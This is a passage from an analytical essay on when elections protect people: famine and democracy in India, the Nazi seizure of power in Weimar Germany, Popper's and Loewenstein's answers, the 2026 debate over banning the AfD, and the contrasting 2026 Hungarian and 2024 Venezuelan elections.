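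Statistical studies face a similar difficulty, because democracies tend to be richer, more peaceful and on better terms with aid donors. Rich countries hardly ever have famines under any kind of government, so the informative cases are the few poor democracies. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer's 2009 study found that democracies had fewer famine deaths but were not immune, which seems more accurate than the claim that democracies never have famines. They argue that even an elected government may do nothing if relief is expensive and the famine affects few voters. Food aid reduced deaths under both kinds of government, but more so in democracies.

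The most recent famines mostly fit the pattern, though the one in Gaza complicates it. In August 2024, the international monitoring system for food crises confirmed famine in a camp in Darfur, in western Sudan, where two armed forces were fighting a civil war and neither had to win elections. A year later it confirmed famine in and around Gaza City. Israel, which has competitive elections and a free press, controlled most of the food entering Gaza, and its government rejected the finding. Gazans could not vote in Israel and had not had an election of their own since 2006. As in Bengal, elections gave little protection to people who could not vote in them.

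### Deaths that make no news

Sen never claimed that democracy ends hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in the two countries. In the mid-1980s, about 12 Indians in every thousand died each year, compared with seven Chinese. In a population of 781 million, the difference came to

0.005 × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million

extra deaths a year. Over eight years that makes about 31 million, roughly as many as the Chinese famine killed by the higher estimates. Not all of these people died of hunger. Many died of diseases that better food, clean water and basic health care would have prevented, and China had done much more about these than India.

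Indian newspapers could have reported chronic malnutrition every day, but a child's death from diarrhoea after years of poor food is not a distinct event like a famine. Kituuka (2010) reposts a press article in which the researcher Banik observes that India's officials respond well to visible threats of famine, less well to starvation in isolated areas, and worst to chronic malnutrition. India had huge stocks of grain at the time, partly because well-organised farmers had pressed the government to buy it at ever higher prices, which made food more expensive for the poor.

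### What voters have to know

A voter who wants to choose a good farm policy has to understand prices, storage, irrigation and trade. To protect people from famine, voters only have to learn that people are starving, hold the government responsible and have someone else to vote for. They can do this without knowing why the harvest failed, and even if they wrongly blame ministers for the drought. This works only if voters can remove the government and journalists can report from the places where people are hungry.

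Voters need to care about a famine as well as know about it. If a famine threatens 400,000 people in a country of twenty million, the victims are only 2% of the population and can't win an election alone. Their protection depends on whether the other 98% care enough to change their votes. Photographs of starving families can make them care, but malnutrition that has been part of village life for generations seldom does.

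## Germany, 1930 to 1933: elections that did not keep a dictator out

Indian voters had some protection from famine because they could dismiss a government that let people starve. Voters in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, seemed to have the same power. Women and men could vote from age 20, they had many parties and newspapers to choose from, and they elected four parliaments between September 1930 and March 1933. They still ended up under a dictator they could not vote out. The Nazi party never won a majority in a free national election, so elections alone do not explain how German democracy ended.

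### From emergency decrees to dictatorship

Article 48 of the constitution let the president issue emergency decrees with the force of law. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel a decree by majority vote, but the president could then dissolve the Reichstag. In March 1930 the last coalition with a majority broke up, and President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. When the Reichstag cancelled Brüning's budget decree in July, Hindenburg dissolved the chamber, and the government soon issued the budget by decree again. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg signed 66 emergency decrees.

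These are the results of the national elections:

| Election | Nazi share of votes | Nazi seats | Communist seats | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 | 54 | 491 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 | 77 | 577 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 | 89 | 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 | 100 | 584 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 | 81 | 647 |

Voters also had a direct choice about Adolf Hitler in the presidential run-off of April 1932. Hindenburg beat him by 53% to 37%, helped by millions of Social Democrats who disliked Hindenburg but wanted to keep Hitler out.

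Hindenburg then replaced Brüning with Franz von Papen, a conservative aristocrat with almost no support in the Reichstag. In July 1932 Papen used an emergency decree to depose the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state, and took control of its police. In September the Reichstag voted against him by 512 to 42, but he already had Hindenburg's order dissolving it.

In the November election the Nazis lost two million votes. Papen's successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, could not find a majority either. Papen, who wanted to return to power, persuaded Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, and Papen, now vice-chancellor, expected the conservatives to control the Nazis. But Hermann Göring, one of those two, took over the Prussian police that Papen had seized. Within weeks he had enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries,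 many of them Nazi stormtroopers.

After a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, assembly and the press, along with protection from arbitrary arrest. The police arrested thousands of Communists. Even in the election of 5 March, which historians do not usually regard as free or fair, the Nazis needed their conservative allies' 8% to reach a majority.

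On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed two thirds of the votes. All 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were absent, most of them in prison, in hiding or abroad, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. All 94 Social Democrats present voted against the act, and 444 deputies voted for it.

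Even if every deputy of the left who was arrested or otherwise absent had attended and voted no, the act would have passed with almost 69% of the vote. If the two Catholic parties had voted no, it would have received about 353 of the 538 votes, just under the two thirds it needed. Their leaders were afraid, and hoped that Hitler would keep his promises to the Church. He might well have seized power anyway if they had refused, but they gave him a legal way to do it. By July the Nazis were the only legal party.

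### Who voted for the Nazis

The ballot was secret, so researchers have to estimate how each group voted. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, compared census and election figures in 681 districts. If a district had 247 domestic employees and cast 635 Nazi votes, anywhere from none to all of them may have voted Nazi. In other districts the range is narrower, and a statistical model combines the information from all the districts.

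The clearest difference was religious. An estimated 44% of Protestants supported the party, compared with 16% of Catholics, whose Church told them not to and had its own party and welfare programmes. The Nazis also did especially well among people whose incomes had collapsed but who were unlikely to lose their jobs, such as shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers, while the unemployed turned more to the Communists. The estimates for occupation are less certain than those for religion, because the model has to estimate 30 unknown numbers for each district from 11 known ones.

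King and colleagues conclude that Germans voted in a fairly ordinary way. In a passage that Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler “normal” in economic context* quotes, they explain the swing mainly by economic disaster, which drove voters from the established parties to increasingly extreme opponents. Germans punished whoever was in office, as American and Australian voters did in the Depression. But this doesn't explain why so many chose a party that wanted to abolish elections. Unemployment was also very high in the United States, where no comparable party came close to power. King and colleagues also mention a shift towards nationalism and antisemitism, which their economic account leaves largely unexplained.

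Government policy made the economic suffering worse. Between 1930 and 1932 Brüning cut spending and raised taxes by decree, partly because he hoped visible hardship would persuade other countries to end Germany's reparations for the First World War. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) found that the Nazis did better where these measures hit harder, even among neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. Where health spending fell more, death rates were higher and support for the Nazis rose more.

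Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. If places typically differed from the average Nazi share by ten percentage points, that would be 2.5 to 5 points. This is substantial, but far too small to explain the party's rise from 2.6% to 37.3%. The comparison also measures only differences between places, so it would miss any support that austerity won the Nazis equally everywhere.

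### Which decisions mattered

Voters made a serious mistake, and many of them had enough information to avoid it. Hitler had tried to overthrow the government by force in 1923, and in 1930 he told a court that he would take power legally and then reshape the state. In July 1932 fewer than a third of all eligible voters chose his party, but that was enough to do great damage. The Nazis and Communists held more than half the seats between them after both elections of 1932. They could bring down any government but would never have formed one together, so the majority against parliamentary democracy did not agree on what should replace it.

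Emergency powers under Article 48 also did damage, by letting a chancellor govern without a majority in parliament. The election of September 1930 was partly a clear protest against austerity, as Galofré-Vilà and colleagues note. In a working parliamentary system, such a result would have forced the chancellor to find a majority or resign. Brüning governed by decree for another 20 months, because he needed Hindenburg's confidence more than the voters'. The Social Democrats tolerated him because they feared that any successor would be worse. Papen later used Article 48 to depose the Prussian government, and Hitler used it to arrest his opponents.

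No election result forced Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. The Nazis had just lost votes, and the economy was beginning to recover. Hindenburg's other options were poor, since a new election might have produced another deadlock, and postponing it would have violated the constitution. Even so, a military government would probably have been less dangerous than Hitler's. A handful of experienced politicians who knew Hitler personally made the final decision, and they all wrongly believed they could control him.

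### Whether educated Germans resisted

There is little evidence that better-informed Germans saw through the Nazis and so might have been safer rulers. According to The Nation's *Who Voted for Hitler?*, the sociologist Richard Hamilton studied district voting records in Germany's 14 largest cities and concluded that the upper and upper middle classes were among the party's core supporters. King and colleagues doubt that this holds for the whole country, because Hamilton inferred class from housing and used districts where nearly everyone belonged to one class, which may not have been typical. But in their own estimates, white-collar workers in Protestant areas were no less likely than average to vote Nazi.

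Students turned to the Nazi Party early, and Nazis took over the leadership of the national student union in 1931, when the party's best result in a national election was still 18%. About 45% of German doctors eventually joined the party, a much larger share than among adults in general, though many joined after 1933 and some joined for their careers. In April 1933 a new law removed Jews and political opponents from public posts, including university chairs. The physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, resigned in protest, and 42 of his colleagues at Göttingen publicly condemned him for it.

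Some educated people did resist, including the students and the professor of the White Rose group, whom the Nazis executed in 1943. Students with poor job prospects also differ from experienced experts, and supporters of epistocracy could fairly say that a diploma is a bad test of political competence. Still, the voters who best resisted Hitler before 1933 were mainly Catholics and organised workers, who seem to have relied more on their Church, unions and parties than on schooling. Extra votes for graduates, on the Belgian model, would probably not have helped.

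Brüning's government is also evidence against simply trusting experts. Brüning had a doctorate in economics and could largely ignore public opinion. Economic historians still argue about how much choice he had, but Germans who thought his policy was ruining them could do little to stop it.

### Popper's question

After the Second World War, some leading Westerners wanted to limit democracy so that the masses could not elect another demagogue, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2009). The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper drew a different lesson in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote in exile in New Zealand. He thought Plato had misled political philosophers by asking who should rule.

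Popper argued that any simple answer to the question of who should rule leads to a paradox. If the majority should always rule, it may decide to hand power to a tyrant. A believer in majority rule must then both accept the tyrant, because the majority chose him, and oppose him, because he will end majority rule. Rule by the wisest person has a similar problem, since that person might tell everyone to obey the majority.

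Popper instead assumed that rulers will often be bad or incompetent, and asked how institutions could stop them from doing too much damage. He called a government a democracy if people can remove it without bloodshed, for example by an election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution. On this view, a democrat can obey a law the majority passed and still think it is wrong. If the majority votes for a tyrant, the democrat can oppose him without contradiction. Popper conceded that such a vote would show that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof.

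This defence doesn't require voters to judge governments well. Suppose they keep or dismiss each one as if by tossing a coin. A terrible government then lasts two terms on average. If they have a 60% chance of dismissing it at each election, it lasts 1/0.6, or about 1.7, terms on average. If they choose a bad successor, they can dismiss that one too.

But this reasoning assumes there will be another election. Suppose each election has a 2% chance of bringing to power someone who abolishes elections. The chance that democracy survives 35 elections is then 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. One such choice can matter more than dozens of ordinary mistakes, because voters cannot correct it.

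Being able to remove rulers also isn't enough if nobody can agree on a replacement. Almost all the Reichstag deputies wanted Papen gone, as the 512 votes against him showed, but they could not agree on a successor. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore lets parliament dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one. Popper later argued for electoral systems that produce two large parties, because voters can then clearly vote one of them out. But the historian Richard Evans, whom Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite, thinks a different electoral system might have given the Nazis even more seats than proportional representation did.

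Popper's test is also of little help in judging a government that mistreats a minority and remains popular, because the majority can remove it but may not want to. And the test does not explain why a ruler who loses an election would obey the result.

### Militant democracy

A democracy can lower the risk of an irreversible choice by keeping some parties off the ballot. Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued for this in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He saw fascism less as a set of ideas than as a technique for gaining power. He thought fascists used the free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament that democracy gave them to destroy it, and that democrats helped them by insisting on treating every party alike. He recommended bans on subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms, and pointed to European democracies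 that had adopted such laws.

Popper accepted a narrower version. He thought people should answer intolerant movements with arguments as long as argument and public opinion can keep those movements in check. But he thought a society may suppress such movements, by force if necessary, when they forbid their followers to listen to arguments and teach them to respond with violence.

The danger is that rulers will call their opponents enemies of democracy. The decree after the Reichstag fire claimed to protect the state from Communist violence, and Hitler used it to destroy his opposition. In 2024, Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party, which had won the most seats in the previous year's election, because the party wanted to reform the law against insulting the monarchy.

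Weimar also had laws of this kind. Several states had banned the Nazi party after Hitler's failed coup, and Brüning's government banned the stormtroopers in April 1932. Papen lifted that ban two months later because he wanted Hitler's support. The Republic's problem was therefore more a shortage of people in power willing to use such laws against the Nazis than a lack of laws. Loewenstein's proposal also depends on such people, and it offers no reliable way to ensure that they, rather than their enemies, hold office.

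### The debate over banning the AfD

Germany's present constitution divides the power to ban parties, to make the power harder to misuse. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that only the government or one of the two chambers of parliament can apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. The court can ban only a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order, or to endanger the country's existence. It has banned two parties, a successor to the Nazis in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. In 2017 it found the aims of the far-right NPD unconstitutional but refused to ban the party, because it thought the NPD too weak to have a chance of achieving them.

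The Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), an anti-immigration party, is clearly not too weak to ban. *Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* reports that it won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, though not a majority of seats. The state's domestic intelligence service has classed the party's branch there as right-wing extremist since 2023, but a ban would take away the chosen party of a very large number of voters. Under the court's 2017 reasoning, a party may be too small to ban for years and then grow so large that a ban would itself damage democracy.

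The debate over banning the AfD gained force after the newsroom Correctiv reported on a November 2023 meeting in Potsdam, where AfD politicians and others discussed pressing people to leave Germany, including citizens from immigrant families. In an open letter in August 2026, more than a thousand lawyers called for proceedings to ban the party, accusing it of violating the constitution's principles of human dignity and democracy (n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026)).

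Later that month the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, proposed proceedings against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, focusing on four eastern state branches. They did not expect a ban on the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Their approach would leave most AfD voters with a party, but someone would have to show which parts of the AfD are dangerous and which are not.

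Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* collects objections to banning the AfD. Chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks the legal hurdles are very high. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns that a case could take years and still fail, and the Bavarian leader Markus Söder warns that it could turn the party into a martyr. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski argues that a ban could damage trust in the state and would not address the concerns behind the AfD's support, such as migration and the economy. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, wants a group of federal and state experts to examine all the legal options first. In a poll in May 2026, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

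A failed case against the AfD would probably help the party, so the quality of the evidence matters a great deal. A ban would not remove voters' grievances, but its purpose is to keep power from people who would not give it back. The court would have to judge whether the AfD's leaders are such people, which means forecasting their intentions, and a mistake in either direction would do serious harm. The AfD's opponents have an interest in the answer, which is a good reason to leave the decision to judges.

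By early December 2026 no one had applied to ban the AfD, though several Social Democratic state interior ministers wanted to examine a ban. The party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application in 2027 (MOZ's *„Sie werden es probieren“*). In Saxony-Anhalt, whether the AfD took office depended on the other deputies. On 8 December its candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, fell one vote short of the 42 he needed in the first secret ballot (Cook, *Germany’s Far-Right AfD Narrowly Loses Key Vote To Run State*), and a second ballot was due the same day. A state premier has far less power than Hitler received in 1933, and the AfD has no private army. But as in 1933, a party without a majority needed help from other politicians, who could refuse it without banning the party.

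## Hungary and Venezuela: when voters can remove a ruler

Popper's test of a democracy was whether people can remove their rulers without bloodshed. But a ruler who has just lost an election usually still commands the police and the army. In April 2026 Viktor Orbán, who had governed Hungary for sixteen years, lost an election and conceded the same night. In July 2024 Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela lost by a much wider margin and stayed in power. Both men ran electoral autocracies, regimes that hold multiparty elections under conditions that heavily favour the ruler.

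### Why a loser would leave

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) as a system in which parties lose elections. He argued that losers obey the result when obeying serves them better than fighting, mainly because they may win next time. In a simple version of this account, *W* is the value of holding office, *p* the chance of winning it back later, *q* the chance that defying the result works, and *c* the cost of defiance, for example in lost trade or bloodshed. The ruler leaves if

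pW ≥ qW − c.

If *W* = 100, *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 20, leaving is worth 30 and defiance is worth 100*q* − 20, so the ruler leaves if *q* is at most 0.5. In general, he leaves if *q* ≤ *p* + *c*/*W*. A ruler is more likely to leave if he expects a fair chance of returning, or if defiance would do him serious harm.

He is less likely to leave office if he expects to end up in prison. Suppose that losing power, whether he leaves willingly or tries to stay and fails, also brings a punishment he counts as a loss of 40. Leaving is now worth 30 − 40 = −10, and defiance is worth 100*q* − 40(1 − *q*) − 20. He leaves only if *q* is at most about 0.36. If he also thinks he has a 5% chance of ever winning again, the limit falls to about 0.18.

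Whether defiance works depends largely on what other people do, and they may be waiting for one another. Barry Weingast described this problem in a 1997 article, *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*. Suppose a ruler takes property worth 4 from each of two groups. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. A group that thinks the other will resist with probability *r* can expect to gain 4*r* − 1 from resisting, so it resists only if *r* is above one quarter. If each group expects the other not to resist, neither does, and the ruler stays in power even though both groups want him gone.

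A clever ruler would rob only one group and give the other a share. The favoured group then has a reason to support him, unless it fears it will be next. Weingast thought a constitution can help by stating in advance what counts as abuse, so that people who disagree about much else know when to act together. An election can also help because, as the political scientist James Fearon has argued, it gives everyone the same signal at the same time, provided people can see the true result.

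### How Orbán tilted the elections

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in 2010 and 68% of the seats. This was more than the two thirds needed to change the constitution, and Fidesz replaced it within a year. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones itself. It also lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, criticised these changes, and parliament ended his term more than three years early.

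Fidesz also filled the Media Council, which regulates broadcasters, with its own nominees. In 2018 businessmen friendly to the party gave more than 400 news outlets to a single pro-government foundation. By 2026, pro-government media made up over 80% of Hungary's traditional media, according to a report by six civil-society groups, published by Political Capital (2026).

The electoral law of 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats. Voters elect 106 members in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. Fidesz abolished the second round of voting in the districts, which had let opposition parties unite behind whichever of their candidates did best in the first round. If Fidesz now gets 24,000 votes in a district and two opposition parties get 18,000 and 8,000, Fidesz wins the seat, although the opposition parties got 26,000 votes between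 them.

Votes from the districts also count towards the list seats. Many countries with mixed systems compensate parties that lose in the districts, and Hungary adds the 18,000 and the 8,000 to the losing parties' lists. But it also adds the votes the winner didn't need, here 24,000 − 18,001 = 5,999, to the winner's list. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2026) calculates that Fidesz would not have won its two-thirds majorities without this rule. Ferenci, in *Fidesz Designed an Electoral System to Keep Them in Power*, describes the results up to 2022, and the last row gives the official figures for 2026:

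| Election | Largest party | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 133 | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 133 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 | 71% |

In both 2014 and 2018, Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority. The district boundaries also helped it. OSW notes that opposition-leaning districts tended to have more inhabitants, so each vote there counted for less.

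### The election of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party in 2024 and took over a dormant party called Tisza. He campaigned against corruption and poor public services, and visited hundreds of towns and villages. Most small opposition parties stood aside for him, so only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990.

The campaign was very unequal. In *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, Hispán (2026) reports for the Council of Europe's observers that state bodies spent public money on messages that matched Fidesz's, and that parliament had abolished the limit on campaign spending the year before. On the main public television news, the government and Fidesz together got about 65% of the airtime, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza got 29%, mostly negative. The state sent political messages to email addresses it had collected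 to inform people about Covid vaccines. Political Capital records that the state lottery company held free concerts in closely contested districts.

Tisza still won 53.2% of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.6%. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) gives the final count as 3,385,890 votes to 2,458,337. Turnout was 79.56%. The previous record in the statistics office's series was 70.5% in 2002 (KSH's *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026)).

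Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, but it would have won about 109 if all the seats had been shared out in proportion to the list votes of the three parties that passed the 5% threshold. The difference arose mainly because Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts. As Kelemen (2026) points out in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, Orbán had expected to face several rivals, so he had built a system that rewarded the largest party, whichever it was.

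Tisza won its two-thirds majority mainly through the districts. The surplus-vote rule seems to have mattered little this time, though people often credit it. Tisza received 928,000 more list votes than Fidesz but won only three more list seats, 45 to 42, because Fidesz had lost in 96 districts and the votes for its losing candidates went to its list. According to Ground News (2026), summarising the Hungarian weekly HVG, Tisza would have had its two-thirds majority even without the surplus votes.

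That surprised most forecasters. OSW's pre-election simulations suggested that Tisza would need a lead of about 17 percentage points for a two-thirds majority, while Fidesz would need 13 because its voters were better spread across the country. Tisza won a two-thirds majority with a lead of 14.6 points. The simulations were based on roughly the old geographic distribution of votes, but Tisza also won in the villages and small towns that had been safest for Orbán.

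Unity alone would not have been enough, since six opposition parties had run together in 2022 and lost by about 20 points. By 2026 Hungary had been through the highest inflation in the European Union, growth had stalled, and the EU had suspended some of Hungary's funding because of corruption and breaches of the rule of law. Kelemen thinks many voters had long known about the corruption and put up with it while their living standards rose. As with famine, voters didn't need to understand the causes as long as they noticed that life was getting worse and had somebody else to vote for.

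### Why Orbán conceded

Orbán had several reasons to accept the result. His party still had 2.4 million voters and many loyal officials in posts that would outlast his government, so he could hope to return. According to Végh's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, open repression or large-scale fraud would also have been an especially costly gamble in a country that depends on foreign investment.

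It would also probably have failed, because party representatives sat in many polling stations, nearly 900 international observers were accredited, and the count was fast and public. Volunteers went to villages where people had reported bribery and intimidation at earlier elections. The lead was 928,000 votes, so a few false returns could not have changed the outcome.

The size of Tisza's win probably mattered a great deal. Throughout the campaign, Fidesz claimed that Brussels and Ukraine were interfering on Tisza's side. Political Capital warns that Fidesz could have used those claims to contest a narrower defeat. If so, Hungarians could remove their government, but they may have needed a much bigger lead than voters in a fair system would.

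Voters had also learned how many others felt as they did. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes villages where local party bosses controlled jobs and people kept their faces blank when politics came up. Then Tisza signs began to appear in the windows of ordinary houses. In Weingast's terms, people who had thought hardly anyone would join them raised their estimate of *r*. Ésik is an activist describing his own side's victory, and nobody measured these expectations before and after. But his account fits the late surge in places where opposing the government had been risky.

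Przeworski's inequality can't prove any of this. Nobody can observe what Orbán thought his chances were, and it is easy to pick values afterwards that explain whatever a ruler did. He may also have thought that a defeated prime minister should leave office. The inequality is more useful for comparing cases, because some of its quantities clearly differed between Hungary and Venezuela.

### Venezuela's tally sheets

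Before Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the authorities barred the most popular opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from standing. A little-known retired diplomat, Edmundo González, ran in her place. Venezuelans vote on machines, and at the end of the day each machine prints a tally sheet with its totals and an identifying code. Party witnesses are entitled to copies. The opposition had trained thousands of witnesses to collect these sheets, and within days it posted scans of about 83% of them online. The sheets showed González with 67% of the vote and Maduro with 30%.

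Maduro would have lost even if he had received every vote on the missing sheets. If the sheets cover similar numbers of voters, the published ones give González about 56 of every 100 votes cast and Maduro 25. Adding the 17 on the missing sheets would bring Maduro only to 42.

The electoral council announced around midnight that Maduro had won with 51.2%, against 44.2% for González and 4.6% for everyone else. It gave the counts as 5,150,092, 4,445,978 and 462,704, each the whole number closest to the stated percentage of the total. With about ten million votes, only about one possible count in 10,000 lies that close to a percentage with one decimal place, so the odds against two candidates' counts both doing so by chance are about 100 million to one. Someone seems to have calculated the votes from the percentages. That could have been a clumsy way of filling in a press statement, but the council,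 blaming a cyberattack, has never published the results for individual polling stations that would settle the matter.

The opposition had an interest in the result, so the authenticity of its sheets matters. A United Nations panel that had observed the election examined a sample of the sheets and found they had the security features of the originals. The Carter Center, an American organisation whose observers the government had invited, said the election could not be considered democratic. The government claimed the sheets were forgeries but did not produce the originals, which would have been the simplest way to prove this.

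Venezuelans therefore had better evidence of the true result than most citizens of autocracies get, and many protested. The security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and more than 20 people died. The supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, confirmed his victory. A judge ordered González's arrest in September, and he fled to Spain. Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

Maduro was likely to succeed in defying the voters because the generals stayed loyal. They had run much of the economy for years and had a lot to lose themselves. Defiance also risked less economic damage than in Hungary, since Venezuela was already under heavy American sanctions and had little foreign investment left to lose. Leaving office looked dangerous because American prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking in 2020 and the International Criminal Court was investigating crimes against humanity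 in Venezuela. Machado offered guarantees for a peaceful handover, but she could not bind American prosecutors or every future Venezuelan government.

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Maduro and flew him to New York to stand trial. Power passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, not to González. Her government began to release political prisoners that month, but she owed her position to Maduro, who had appointed her, and to the American attack, not to the votes cast in 2024. Maduro's capture may persuade some other autocrats to leave while they can still negotiate, and may convince others that they are safe only as long as they hold power.

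### Whether voters punish their own side

Citizens could stop such a ruler more easily before he takes over the courts and the army. But at that stage he often has real majority support, so some of his own voters would have to turn against him.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether they would in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of imaginary candidates and asked which they would vote for. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' parties and policies, and randomly gave some candidates an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, prosecuting journalists, or ignoring rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Any difference in support between candidates with and without these positions must therefore be due to the positions.

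Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12% of their support on average. But much of this loss came from choices where voters could easily punish them, such as those between two candidates of the same party. When the candidates came from different parties, only about 3.5% of voters abandoned an undemocratic candidate they would otherwise have chosen. A swing of that size would turn a victory by 53 to 47 into a defeat, but a ruler heading for 54 to 46 would still win. Strong partisans and people with more extreme views were the least willing to switch.

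People may show more principle in a survey than when they vote, so Graham and Svolik also looked at a real election. In May 2017 Greg Gianforte, a Republican candidate for Congress in Montana, assaulted a reporter the evening before the vote, after many people had already voted by post. He won, but comparing postal votes with those cast on the day suggested that some voters punished him, mainly in less partisan areas.

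Later experiments have mostly supported the main result. Kristian Frederiksen (2022) ran a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea, and found that voters punish undemocratic behaviour, including by politicians they consider competent. Gabor Simonovits and colleagues (2022) found that Americans approve more of weakening checks on the president when their own party holds the office. Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) found that people often don't see an act as undemocratic if it serves a policy they like. This is more troubling for Weingast's solution, because a ruler's supporters and opponents will not resist together if they can't agree that he has broken the rules.

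Alia Braley and colleagues (2023) found that American partisans greatly overestimate how willing the other side is to break democratic rules. Telling people the true figures made them less willing to break the rules themselves. Some voters who seem indifferent to democracy may therefore be afraid that only their own side will follow the rules.

Hungary fits these results fairly well. Fidesz rewrote the constitution and the electoral law in its first term, then won three more elections. After prices had soared, its list vote fell from about 3.06 million in 2022 to 2.46 million in 2026, so it kept four fifths of its votes. Tisza won by attracting nearly all the previous opposition voters, several hundred thousand former Fidesz supporters, and many people who had not voted before.

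### Limits that protect and limits that entrench

If voters rarely punish a popular leader for weakening democracy, institutions have to restrain him. Courts, constitutions and supermajority rules stop a majority from doing what it wants. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *Tyranny of the Minority* (2023) that some of these limits are essential to democracy and others damage it. They think a majority should not be able to abolish free speech or cancel the next election, because then people could not form a new majority against it. But a minority that has lost an election should not be able to govern, or to block everything indefinitely. One of their examples of excessive minority power is the United States Senate, where California, with nearly 40 million people, has as many seats as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000, and 41 of the 100 senators can block most laws.

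The legal scholar John Hart Ely drew a similar line in 1980, arguing that courts should mainly keep the political process open and leave most policy to elected politicians. By this standard, a court protects democracy when it stops a government from closing opposition newspapers, but not when it preserves the last government's tax rates.

The line is harder to draw in divided societies. Northern Ireland's assembly requires support from both unionists and nationalists for some decisions. This gives each side a veto, which can paralyse government, but without it one community might refuse to take part.

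Many important laws in Hungary need a two-thirds majority. This rule is a safeguard when it forces parties to compromise, as intended, but it can also entrench the laws of a party that wins two thirds of the seats alone. When Fidesz did so, it could write these laws without anyone else's consent, and afterwards any party with 67 of the 199 seats could have stopped a new majority from changing them. If Tisza had won 130 seats instead of 141, it could have governed but could not have changed the electoral law.

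Long terms of office work similarly. A judge with a nine-year term can risk annoying the government. A court is likely to be balanced as well as independent if different governments appoint different judges, but if one party fills every seat, long terms extend its influence after it loses power. Hispán notes that the terms of the seven elected members of Hungary's election commission run until September 2031, well after the parliamentary election due in 2030. Verfassungsblog's *Péter Magyar’s Cincinnatus Moment* (2026) therefore expected the new government to have more trouble with people than with laws.

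### What Tisza has done with two thirds

Magyar took office in May 2026 with the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán had in 2010. His government quickly ended the state of emergency that had let Orbán rule by decree. It closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had investigated journalists and charities in the name of fighting foreign influence. It also set up a body to recover stolen public property. After parliament passed a new media law, public television suspended its news programme and displayed an apology for years of lying (Szijarto, 2026, *Will Hungary’s Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?*).

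Other measures look more like Orbán's own. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts years already served, so in practice it bars Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. On 13 July parliament passed another amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. This amendment let parliament remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, if he refused to sign a constitutional amendment. New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that the amendment also made Constitutional Court judges retire at 70 and limited members of parliament to twelve years.

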